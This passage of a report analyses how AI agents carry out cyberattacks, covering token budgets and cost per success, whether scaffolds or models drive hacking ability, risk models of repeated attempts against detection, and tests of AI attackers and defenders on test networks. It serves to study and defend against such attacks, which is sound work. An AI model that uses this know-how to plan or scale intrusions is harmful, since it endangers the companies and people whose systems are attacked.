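With a limit of one million tokens, the operator pays for 100 attempts and none succeed. Raising the limit from two million to five million costs another $270 and brings 30 more successes. Beyond that, most of the money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong or face a problem the model can't solve. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell and then rose in the same way on their difficult tasks.

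AISI suggests that testers look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, to avoid paying for unproductive tokens. In the example, that budget is five million tokens, which would be a poor limit for a safety test because the tester would miss a fifth of the successes.

Those last ten successes cost $90 each. If all 100 attempts are at the same task, the operator would do better to stop each attempt at five million tokens and start a new one, which costs an average of $11.75 per success. But if each attempt is at a different task, the ten late successes may be on tasks that no short attempt can solve.

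The price of tokens can matter as much as the number used. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two of which anyone can download. On hacking tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. But a low price doesn't help if the model can't do the task, and on The Last Ones DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker Anthropic model than Opus 4.5.

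Cost per success can also fall quickly from one model to the next. On Zero Energy, where every completed Astra run succeeded, the median cost was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an earlier drop on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, where GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. GPT-6 Astra still did not solve most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any in the hardest group.

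## How much of an agent's ability comes from the scaffold and how much from the model?

An operator who wants better results can buy more tokens or switch to a better model or scaffold. In 2026 several security companies argued that the scaffold, with the expertise built into it, now matters more than the model. Their best-known examples suggest that a cheap model in a good scaffold can match the strongest model available. Controlled comparisons of well-made scaffolds usually find much smaller differences in success, though sometimes large differences in cost.

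### Booz Allen's ranking of 18 models

*The Offensive Frontier*, a September 2026 report from the American consulting firm Booz Allen, ranks 18 models by how well they can carry out a cyberattack. Each model's score is the average of two parts. One measures how well it finds flaws in software without seeing the source code. The other measures how far it gets in taking over a defended test network, based on the network's logs rather than the model's own account.

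Each model issued commands one at a time, with no predefined tools and no scaffold beyond the minimal loop needed to run the commands and return the results. Claude Mythos scored 80 and the runner-up, Grok-4.5, scored 49. Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, came 15th with 13. But Booz Allen also reports that "Claude Sonnet" rivalled Mythos once the firm paired it with a scaffold built for attacks.

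The evidence for this claim is a single sentence. Booz Allen does not give the version of Sonnet, its new score, the number of runs or any description of the scaffold. It also does not say whether Mythos would have improved with the same scaffold. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* assumed the model was Sonnet 5 and concluded that the scaffold had closed a 67-point gap.

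The two parts of the score make that reading doubtful. Sonnet 5 scored 27 for attacking the network and 0 for finding flaws, while Mythos scored 86 and 74. If the scaffold had raised Sonnet 5's network score to 86 but left its flaw-finding score at 0, its overall score would be 43, which would put it fourth. To reach 80, it would have had to go from scoring 0 for finding flaws to being one of the best models at it. Booz Allen may have meant only the attack on the network.

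Finding flaws is also where the models differed most. Nearly all of them did well on a flaw that Booz Allen planted in a small program. On a real, previously unknown flaw in a large software library, nine frontier models all scored zero. One analysed the right component but dismissed it as safe. The same paragraph of the report states that Anthropic's frontier models identified the flaw and that only Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it, which is hard to reconcile with the nine zeros. Booz Allen offers no evidence that a scaffold helped any model with this flaw.

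Booz Allen (2026) announced the report together with Vellox Labs Guile, its product for defending against autonomous AI attacks. Such a product is worth more if cheap models are dangerous too, so the firm has a commercial interest in the claim about Sonnet. The claim may still be true, but outsiders can't check it without the missing details.

The 28 October update of Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) ranks 30 models. The firm again tested them without a scaffold and published no results with one. Claude Opus 5 now leads, having taken full control of the test network in every attempt. Three models have reached what Booz Allen calls the autonomous frontier, up from one in September, and the best score by a Chinese model for attacking the network rose from 47 to 70. Newer models therefore closed much of the gap within two months without a scaffold.

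### Small models and the flaws Mythos found

The argument for the scaffold began in April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and restricted access to the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of the security company AISLE, tested whether much weaker models could find the same flaws. He isolated the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased and asked small, cheap models to assess it. Each model got one prompt and no tools.

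All eight models detected a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. A subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, was much harder. One small open model, GPT-OSS-120b, produced the full explanation and another, Kimi K2, came close. Most did neither, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust.

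Fort concludes that the advantage in AI security lies in the system, not the model. He uses "system" to mean everything that chooses where to look, checks the findings, discards the false ones and wins the trust of the software's maintainers. If cheap models are good enough at recognising flaws, an operator can have them read all the code, but would have to choose which parts to give an expensive model. Anthropic's own results also came from a system. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that most experiments with Mythos used Claude Code, which is a scaffold.

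AISLE sells such a system and, on its website, *AI That Secures the World's Critical Software*, advertises flaw discovery that is ten times more cost-efficient than Mythos.

### Repaired code and whole files

A model that calls all code faulty will flag every real flaw. Soon after Fort published the test, a reader gave the repaired FreeBSD code to one of the small models, which still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the original and repaired code. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw in every run on both versions, so their reports didn't indicate whether the flaw was there.

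Fort accepted the criticism and argued that it shows why the rest of the system is necessary. A second test put this to work. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes a scanner that has a cheap model examine every file in a codebase separately and then review its own findings. The models now had to find the FreeBSD flaw in a whole file of 1,653 lines. Three open models took part in both tests, with three runs in each condition:

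| Model | Isolated code: found the flaw | Isolated code: cleared the repair | Whole file, with scanner: found the flaw | Whole file, with scanner: cleared the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-OSS-20b always raised a false alarm without the scanner but was fairly useful with it. The scanner did not do the same for Qwen3 32B, which missed the flaw in two of three runs. The last column also makes the scanner look somewhat better than it is, because it counts only false reports of this flaw, not anything else the models wrongly flagged in the file.

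AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. The team examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings with help from coding assistants and reported several as real. By the time of writing, a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed one bug, and the project's security team was investigating a memory error about 26 years old. Fort puts the model costs for all the tests and scans at under $100, excluding human work.

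This is better evidence than the first test, because nobody told the model where to look and some of the bugs were new. It does not show that the scanner can replace a strong model. AISLE had earlier found 15 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the scanner reliably detected only a handful of them. Fort does not report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent test, ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models. A second run found the known flaw, but the scanner also reported so many false findings that the flaw was hard to spot.

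Semgrep, which sells software for scanning code, objected that recognising a flaw in isolated code is far easier than discovering it. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the company gave five models, including three of the leading models of the time, the complete files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and asked them, in a plain prompt, to find the vulnerability. The models named the right function as the main problem in only three of 80 runs, and none of those three produced a complete explanation.

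Semgrep then showed the models only the faulty function. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro now recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 of their runs, although Gemini still missed the OpenBSD flaw every time. The result supports the objection to AISLE's first test. It also supports part of Fort's argument, because the models could recognise the FreeBSD flaw once the search had been narrowed, which a scaffold can do. Vidoc Security, another vendor, put GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in an open-source scaffold with a structured review and concluded that public models already have the abilities Anthropic had described.

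By August, Semgrep itself was arguing that the scaffold matters more than the model. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) covers one type of flaw, in which an application lets one user open another user's records. The test code contained 144 confirmed cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many of them in the best of three scaffolds as in the worst. Semgrep considers this gap larger than any between models, but it is only slightly larger. Among models run with a standard prompt, the best found 38.2% of the flaws and the worst 6.7%, a ratio of 5.7. One of the three scaffolds was also Semgrep's own product, built for this kind of work.

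Mythos found only 13.9% of these flaws, fewer than most of the other models. But Semgrep could run it only inside Anthropic's security scaffold, which was looking for many types of flaw at once, and scored its answers by a different method. Semgrep acknowledges that the model's effect can't be separated from the scaffold's in this result.

### Comparing scaffolds that already work

In February 2026, METR found no statistically significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have spent years refining, over other scaffolds. It measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct scaffold, and that of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. When METR randomly resampled its results to see how far chance could explain the differences, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. If scaffolds generally mattered more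 than models, the two companies' products should have done much better than a simple loop.

Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage because they were designed for users who check in on the work, and METR's tasks have no user. METR also thought that better prompts against giving up early might have helped moderately. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in Codex. The METR researcher doubted that it would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large gain. Earlier checks with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements either.

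*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the most careful comparison so far. It tested seven models on repairs to real software, running them in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. It also repeated many of the runs with nothing changed, a control that most studies lack. This control matters because an agent's results vary from run to run, so two scaffolds can seem to differ when running one of them twice would have produced the same difference. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks four of the models solved, and each number is from one run.

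| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

Results change far more from one model to another than from one scaffold to another. Switching the scaffold typically changed the outcome on 13% of these tasks, the same share as repeating a run, while switching the model changed it on 26%. On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, the scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, and in a separate test its command line, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score each time.

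The scaffold did matter with some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 70% of the larger set, compared with 78% for Claude Code and 79% for mini-SWE-agent. One likely reason is that OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored highest of the three on the hardest tasks, 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. An operator therefore can't choose a scaffold based on results with another model.

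The scaffold made a larger difference when Starace tested agents on general research questions instead of software repairs. The questions come from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that requires web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

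That figure leaves out attempts that hit a software fault. If they count as failures, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points, because the fault mostly affected the two scaffolds with planners. The ReAct agent also had a web browser in place of the search tool, and no text editor. The other two scaffolds had the same tools as each other and gave Opus about the same advantage over ReAct, so the tools may account for a good part of that advantage. Starace also turned off every model's reasoning mode, and a scaffold that makes the model write a plan may partly make up for that.

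The choice of scaffold mattered much less for GPT-5.5, with gaps of 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The three Anthropic models fit this prediction on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, but not on the harder ones, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

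### Why the gains vary so much

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Booz Allen compared a purpose-built scaffold with a bare loop, and AISLE's first test used a single prompt. Both METR and Liu and Han compared scaffolds that could all run commands, read files and react to errors. In the date program, an agent that can run the tests has a large advantage over a model that can't, but refining how it runs them adds little.

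A scaffold can also look weak because its connection to the benchmark is faulty. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that links it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a complete one. They also cite a benchmark on which five scaffolds running the same model differed by 4.9 points, while twelve models in the same scaffold differed by 16.8.

The gain also depends on how close the model already is to success. In the earlier 20-step task, suppose a better scaffold halves the error rate at each step.

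| Success per step before | Whole task before | Whole task after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 3.9% | 4 |
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 24 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 95% | 5 |

The same scaffold adds 24 points for the model in the middle and only a few for the other two. This fits the results for Opus 4.7, which already answered most of GAIA's easier questions correctly and gained little on them, but gained a lot on the harder ones. It also fits Booz Allen's remark that most models stopped just short of taking over the network and that simple supporting software let some of them do it. The Sonnet example fits less well if the model was Sonnet 5, which got no further than entering the network when it had no scaffold.

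A scaffold can also hurt performance. Haiku got only 22.6% of the easier questions right with the scaffold that plans everything in advance, which explains part of its large gap on those questions. A weak model may write a bad plan and then follow it.

How much the scaffold contributes also depends on the task. A software repair task usually comes with a description of the fault, and a capable model can find the relevant files with a command line. Liu and Han found that a model edited much the same files whichever scaffold it ran in. When the task is to find an unknown flaw among thousands of files, the model has no indication of where to start, so a scaffold contributes more by narrowing the search or making sure the model reads every file. This, along with their commercial interest, may be why security companies report larger scaffold effects than people who test coding agents do.

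No fixed share of an agent's ability comes from the scaffold. Suppose a weak model solves 5% of a set of tasks in a bare loop and 30% in a good scaffold, while a strong model solves 20% and 80%. Going from the weak model in the bare loop to the strong model in the good scaffold adds 75 percentage points. An operator who improves the scaffold first will attribute 25 of those points to it, while one who changes the model first will attribute 60 to it.

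### Similar success at a different cost

Scaffolds with similar success rates can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For either model, the scaffolds' success rates were within 8 percentage points of one another, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, which used the fewest.

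The true difference is probably much smaller. Goose's total is about 750 tokens per turn with one of the models. That is very little for an agent that rereads its instructions and history before each step, so the total may leave out the repeated text. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible factor. OpenCode and the third scaffold, OpenHands, counted tokens in the same way, and their totals differed by a factor of 1.4 for one model and 1.8 for the other.

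Liu and Han calculated costs from prices as well as token counts. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, an attempt cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

Some of the difference comes from instructions. Claude Code sends the model 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Over 100 steps, that adds up to 1.66 million tokens for Claude Code and 80,000 for mini-SWE-agent, even if both run the same commands. The cost rises by less than the token count, because model providers charge much less for text they have just processed. A scaffold with short instructions can also use more tokens overall if the model takes more steps in it, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did in mini-SWE-agent.

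Gundlach, Brown and colleagues report the largest effects on price. They analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard that records accuracy and cost. In the strongest cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to one made for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that improvements in AI methods cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so such a switch can match two years of those improvements. Other switches made models more expensive, less accurate or both.

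Gundlach and colleagues also report that differences between scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than differences between models. They addressed a different question from Liu and Han by comparing performance at a given cost, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Stronger models usually cost more, so holding cost fixed removes part of their advantage. Most of the comparisons also used one general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and Gundlach and colleagues note that a different baseline would have changed many of the results. The specialised scaffolds may be too closely fitted to their benchmarks to do as well elsewhere.

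A cheaper scaffold can raise an operator's chance of success on a fixed budget, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time in two scaffolds, but costs $1 in one and $4 in the other. With $40, the operator can make 40 attempts in the cheaper scaffold, for an 87% chance of at least one success, or 10 in the other, for a 40% chance.

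## Why does the same model pose a different threat when it can keep trying?

A cheap scaffold can let an attacker make 40 attempts for what 10 would otherwise cost, just as it can for a programmer. The threat depends on the chance that an attack works, but also on how many people can attack, how often they try, how many targets they can reach and how much damage each success does. Running the model in a loop can raise most of these numbers without any change to the model itself. How far it raises them depends largely on what happens after a failed attempt, above all whether anyone notices it.

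### From one attack to a year of damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly damage from one kind of cyberattack by multiplying four quantities:

yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They did this for nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable institutions. Their most detailed example is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They estimate that, without AI, ten criminal groups of about ten people each use one particular method to attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. Each group makes 200 attacks a year, and 6.4% succeed. Each successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, since only about 30% of victims pay. This comes to 128 successful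 attacks and about $102 million in damage a year.

The factors multiply, so modest increases in several of them produce a large increase in damage. If the number of groups, the number of attacks per group and the success rate each rose by half, the damage would reach about $350 million.

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of getting through each of nine stages, such as 60% for the first break-in. If an agent could try every stage twice, with independent results, its chance of completing the whole attack would rise from 6.4% to about 45% with the same model. The real gain would be smaller, because some of these chances reflect differences between companies. For example, a second try doesn't help against a company that keeps a backup cut off from its network.

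### What the loop changes

The most direct change is in the number of attacks. In the ransomware example, each group member accounts for about 20 attacks a year. Lorica (2026) points out in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* that a person has limited time and attention, while an agent can try thousands of paths and easily abandon those that fail. Lorica advises companies to plan for attackers who "can afford to fail". For example, a company should not leave an internal system exposed in the hope that nobody will have the patience to find it.

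Lower costs also make more targets profitable to attack. Suppose a successful attack on a small firm brings in $1,000, and one attempt in 20 works. An expert whose time costs $500 per attempt would spend $10,000 per success, so the firm isn't worth attacking. An agent that costs $10 per attempt would spend $200 per success. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect agents to make many previously ignored systems worth attacking.

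Attack software could already reach thousands of machines at once, but it did the same thing to each. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) notes that defences that hold against one such attempt will typically hold against them all. Agents can vary their approach, so a target that withstands one attempt may fall to the next. Still, copies of one model often try similar things, so a thousand attempts by agents are less likely to include a success than a thousand independent ones.

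The number of attackers depends partly on skill. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) expect AI to make rare expertise available to average criminals, though they call their projections speculation. The number also depends on who can get a capable model. A company can cut off a customer who misuses its model but can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. In AISI's 2025 tests, downloadable models were six to ten months behind the best ones at hacking, and the gap has since narrowed.

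However, attackers need more than skill. Some of the experts who advised Murray and colleagues thought the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation was being accepted as a partner. One such operation, LockBit, asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit. The experts disagreed about whether AI would also raise ransoms. Some thought that what the victim can afford sets the limit, while others thought stronger AI could find ways to extract more.

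### Estimates of the effect of AI

Murray and colleagues also estimated how the four quantities would change if attackers had unrestricted access to the best AI of October 2025. Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur invoice fraud. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the estimates assumed that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. No single factor explained the increases, and the number of attacks per attacker was never the largest cause of change. The reasons given were that more attacks would attract more police attention and require more infrastructure.

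This is at most weak evidence against the idea that persistence makes agents dangerous. The study measured AI ability by the hardest test task a model could solve in a single attempt, which leaves out much of what an agent gains from running in a loop. Most of the estimates also came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five security specialists. Nine human experts assessed only the ransomware attacks on smaller companies, and they expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

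The estimates are also very uncertain. For that scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of yearly damage with AI ranged from about $9 million to $1.7 billion, even after excluding the most extreme 10%. Murray and colleagues did not model how defenders would respond, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Resettable and stateful settings

An attacker's ability to use extra attempts depends on whether the setting is resettable or stateful. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to hacking.

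An attacker who studies a program on their own computer is in a resettable setting. After each failure they can restart the program, and nobody else knows that they tried. Another attempt takes only more computation, so they can make the 45 attempts that turn a 5% chance of success into a 90% one.

A login page that locks an account after five wrong passwords is a stateful setting. Five attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, give only a 23% chance of getting in before the account locks. A failure may also lead the defender to record more activity or block the attacker's address, which makes later attempts harder. The agent can't undo a bad step, so it has to continue from wherever that step left it. Wei and colleagues treat stateful settings as allowing only one attempt, which is stricter than many real systems.

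Many attacks involve both settings, because an attacker can search widely used software for flaws in private but has to exploit them on somebody else's machine. Having many similar targets also works like a reset. If a thousand companies run the same software, an attacker locked out of one can start again at the other 999.

Defenders can prevent some of those fresh starts by warning one another. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose an international exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others would pool signs of attacks by agents. They argue that such an exchange matters more as attackers spread their work over several models and platforms, because no single company then sees the whole attack.

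### A 40% improvement for less than $36

Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The basic agent solved 58% of the test puzzles on average in a single attempt. With eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics chip, costing less than $36, the researchers raised the success rate to above 80% without a stronger model or outside expertise. The most effective method did not change the model's weights.

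The gain applies to settings that can be reset after a failed attempt. The researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, but the 58% is for a single attempt, so part of the improvement comes from allowing more attempts (pass@k). Most of the improvements that take little compute would not be available in a stateful setting, where the agent can't reset the environment and try again. The test also had only 36 puzzles and no defender.

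The model is now old, and the puzzles were easy enough that a current model would have little room to improve. Extra attempts and rounds helped less and less, partly because the agent sometimes got stuck repeating the same command. The result therefore can't be used to predict how much a modern agent would gain against a real company. But it shows that a test of one basic agent can greatly underestimate what the same model can do for someone with $36 to spend.

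### What detection does

In a stateful setting, each failure gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that the defender catches a failed one. Suppose the attacker keeps going until one of the two happens. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways:

- It succeeds, with chance p.
- It fails and the defender catches it, with chance (1 − p)d.
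- It fails unnoticed, and the attacker tries again.

An unnoticed failure puts the attacker back where they started, so only the balance between the first two outcomes matters:

chance of success before discovery = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance of success per attempt | Defender catches 1% of failures | Defender catches 10% | Defender catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 10% |
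| 20% | 96% | 71% | 33% |

An attacker who has a 5% chance of success per attempt and is never detected will eventually succeed if they keep trying. If the defender catches one failure in ten, the attacker's chance falls to 34%, and the attack lasts about seven attempts on average. If the defender catches half of them, the chance is 10%, only twice that of a single attempt. Detection therefore removes most of the advantage of persistence, although it does little to stop an attacker who is likely to succeed at the first attempt.

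In the formula, the attack ends when the defender discovers it, but the defender still has to shut the attacker out. Lorica recommends measuring how long this takes, since a company that needs three approvals and a meeting to cancel a password may act too late. If the defender catches half of all failures but the agent can make ten more attempts between being discovered and being shut out, its overall chance of success rises from 10% to 46%.

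### Many attackers and many layers

Detection is also less reassuring when there are many attackers. If ten people attack independently and each has a 10% chance of succeeding before being detected, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

Lohn examines whether several layers of defence can make up for this. In the model, an attacker has to break through every layer, risks discovery with each failed attempt and never has to break the same layer twice. With 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of detecting each failure, Lohn calculates that there is less than a 5% chance that any of 100,000 attackers would succeed. Doubling the detection rate would reduce that chance to about one in 100 million.

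These figures are too optimistic because the calculation gives every attacker the average number of failures. Some attackers will be luckier than that, and with 100,000 of them, the result depends on the luckiest. By the formula above, an attacker has a 51% chance of passing one such layer undiscovered and about a one in 22,000 chance of passing all 15, so at least one of the 100,000 would almost certainly get through.

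Lohn's broader conclusion, that a small improvement in defence can offset a very large increase in attackers, still holds after the correction. Going from 15 layers to 22 would bring the chance of any success back below 5%, and doubling the detection rate with the original 15 would bring it to about 1%. But the layers have to fail independently, and they don't if one stolen password opens several of them.

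### Do agents make more noise?

Thousands of attempts should be easier to notice than a few. Human attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alarms, and an agent that works as fast as it can loses that protection. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), which tested agents for simulated attacks, reports that they repeatedly left the kinds of traces that standard monitoring tools can record. It does not establish how often those traces would set off an alarm.

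Mittelsteadt and colleagues agree that every retry gives the defender another chance to detect the attack, but they expect agents to be harder to recognise than older attack software. Much detection relies on patterns from earlier attacks, and an agent can change its code and behaviour during an attack. It can also blend in with the agents that companies use to run their computers.

Agents could also overwhelm defenders with alerts. Suppose a security team would catch half of all failed attempts if it could investigate every alert, but has time for only one in ten. It then catches 5% of failed attempts, and an attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt succeeds before being caught 51% of the time instead of 10%. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore recommend using AI to sort the alerts.

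In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 attack test networks with and without AI defenders. They scored the agent by how many "flags", or hidden markers, it captured within an hour.

| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 flags | 20 of 30 flags |
| AI defender on one machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
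| AI defenders covering every machine | 0 | 0 |

Defending a single machine did little to stop the attack on the larger network, because the attacker could use similar machines. Defending every machine stopped the attack completely, and a single defender with access to all of them cost less than $3 when it ran on Opus 4.6.

The defenders' complete success on the larger network involved making every server unreachable, which would also have stopped a real company's work. The defenders knew the network's layout and had administrator access, while the attacker had to explore. Most of the researchers came from two companies that were testing their own products.

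In a separate test on a simulated company network, the defenders had a 30-minute head start. A smaller model detected the attacker ten times as fast as Opus 4.6 did, but then locked itself out and left compromised passwords in use. Because of these mistakes, the early detection made little difference, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

### Defenders can run the same loops first

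A defender can use agents to attack its own systems before a criminal does. The defender has an advantage because it can copy a system and reset the copy after every attempt, while an outsider has to deal with the live version. AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems, and every model found something worth fixing.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each attempt by an agent has a 5% chance of finding any particular one. An attacker who goes first has a 40% chance of finding at least one flaw in a single attempt. If the defender first makes 45 attempts and repairs every flaw they find, about one flaw remains, and the attacker's chance per attempt falls to 5%. These repairs also protect against every later attacker who uses a similar agent, though a stronger model may find flaws that this one can't.

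Researchers disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from agents. Zhuo and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that attackers will gain more, and argue that defenders should respond by teaching agents to hack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier contest in which agents attacked and defended at the same time, and their results in the two roles did not differ significantly.

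The threat depends heavily on how quickly repairs reach the systems that need them. Adkins and colleagues imagine companies that automatically search for flaws and repair them before releasing their software. They also suggest that customers might write their own repairs without waiting for the vendor, which raises questions about whether the repairs work and who is liable if they don't. But the small, neglected systems that agents make worth attacking are probably the least likely to have anyone running these searches or installing the repairs.

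### Where people still set the pace

Running an agent in a loop saves an attacker less time if a person often has to step in. *Autonomous Adversary* found that fully autonomous agents were often unreliable, for example in how they handled passwords, and concluded that an expert should oversee them. That advice is for companies that test their own defences. These companies also need an expert to keep the agent within agreed limits, which a criminal may not care about.

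Sometimes the operator has very little to do. In the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the operator started each attack with a single message. The agent occasionally paused during long sessions, and the operator then told it to continue but gave no tactical advice.

Other parts of a crime are harder to hand over to agents. At a 6.4% success rate, a ransomware group that makes 200 attacks a year has about 13 victims to negotiate with. If agents let it make 2,000 attacks, it would have 128. Unless agents can also negotiate and collect the money, the group would soon run short of people again, and further attacks would bring in little extra income. Those attacks could still do a great deal of damage, since most of the cost to victims comes from recovery rather than the ransom.

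### When feedback takes weeks

Wei and colleagues argue that hacking is well suited to repeated attempts because an attacker can usually tell at once whether one has worked. In laboratory biology, someone has to run an experiment and wait for a result that may be ambiguous.

Suppose each of an agent's ideas has a 5% chance of working and its operator has 30 days. If software can check an idea in ten minutes, the agent can test 4,320 ideas one after another and will almost certainly succeed. If each check takes a week in a laboratory, it can test only four, with a 19% chance that at least one works. Running experiments side by side saves time, but each one still needs materials, equipment and skilled work. Failed experiments also use up supplies, so the laboratory cannot be fully reset after each attempt.

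The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits this reasoning but doesn't test it directly. Larger budgets helped most where agents could check their own work and barely helped in medical conversations. But those conversations tested advice rather than laboratory work, so they are only a rough guide to biology.

Slow feedback in biology weakens the argument that running the same model in a loop makes it far more dangerous. That argument would be stronger if simulations or automated laboratories could give fast and reliable results. A simulation that often passed bad ideas would be much less useful, for the same reason that weak software tests limit repeated sampling. Slow feedback does not show that AI poses little threat in biology, because a model may give useful knowledge or advice in its first answer. A single-shot test can measure much of that.

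Feedback can be slow in hacking too. Lohn points out that an attacker who relies on deceptive messages has to wait for people to read them. Defenders can also add delays by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting how fast data can leave a network or locking accounts after failed logins. A faster model can't shorten these delays, which give defenders more time to respond.

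## What have real attacks and incidents shown?

Delaying an attack helps a defender only if somebody reacts while it is still under way. In some of the fastest attacks on record, agents have broken into a company's main systems in less than ten hours. But such cases are a small share of those that AI companies and investigators have reported. Up to early 2026, most of the people Anthropic caught using its models for hacking were writing malicious software. Even in the most autonomous campaigns, a person usually chose the targets and made the main decisions.

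### 832 banned accounts

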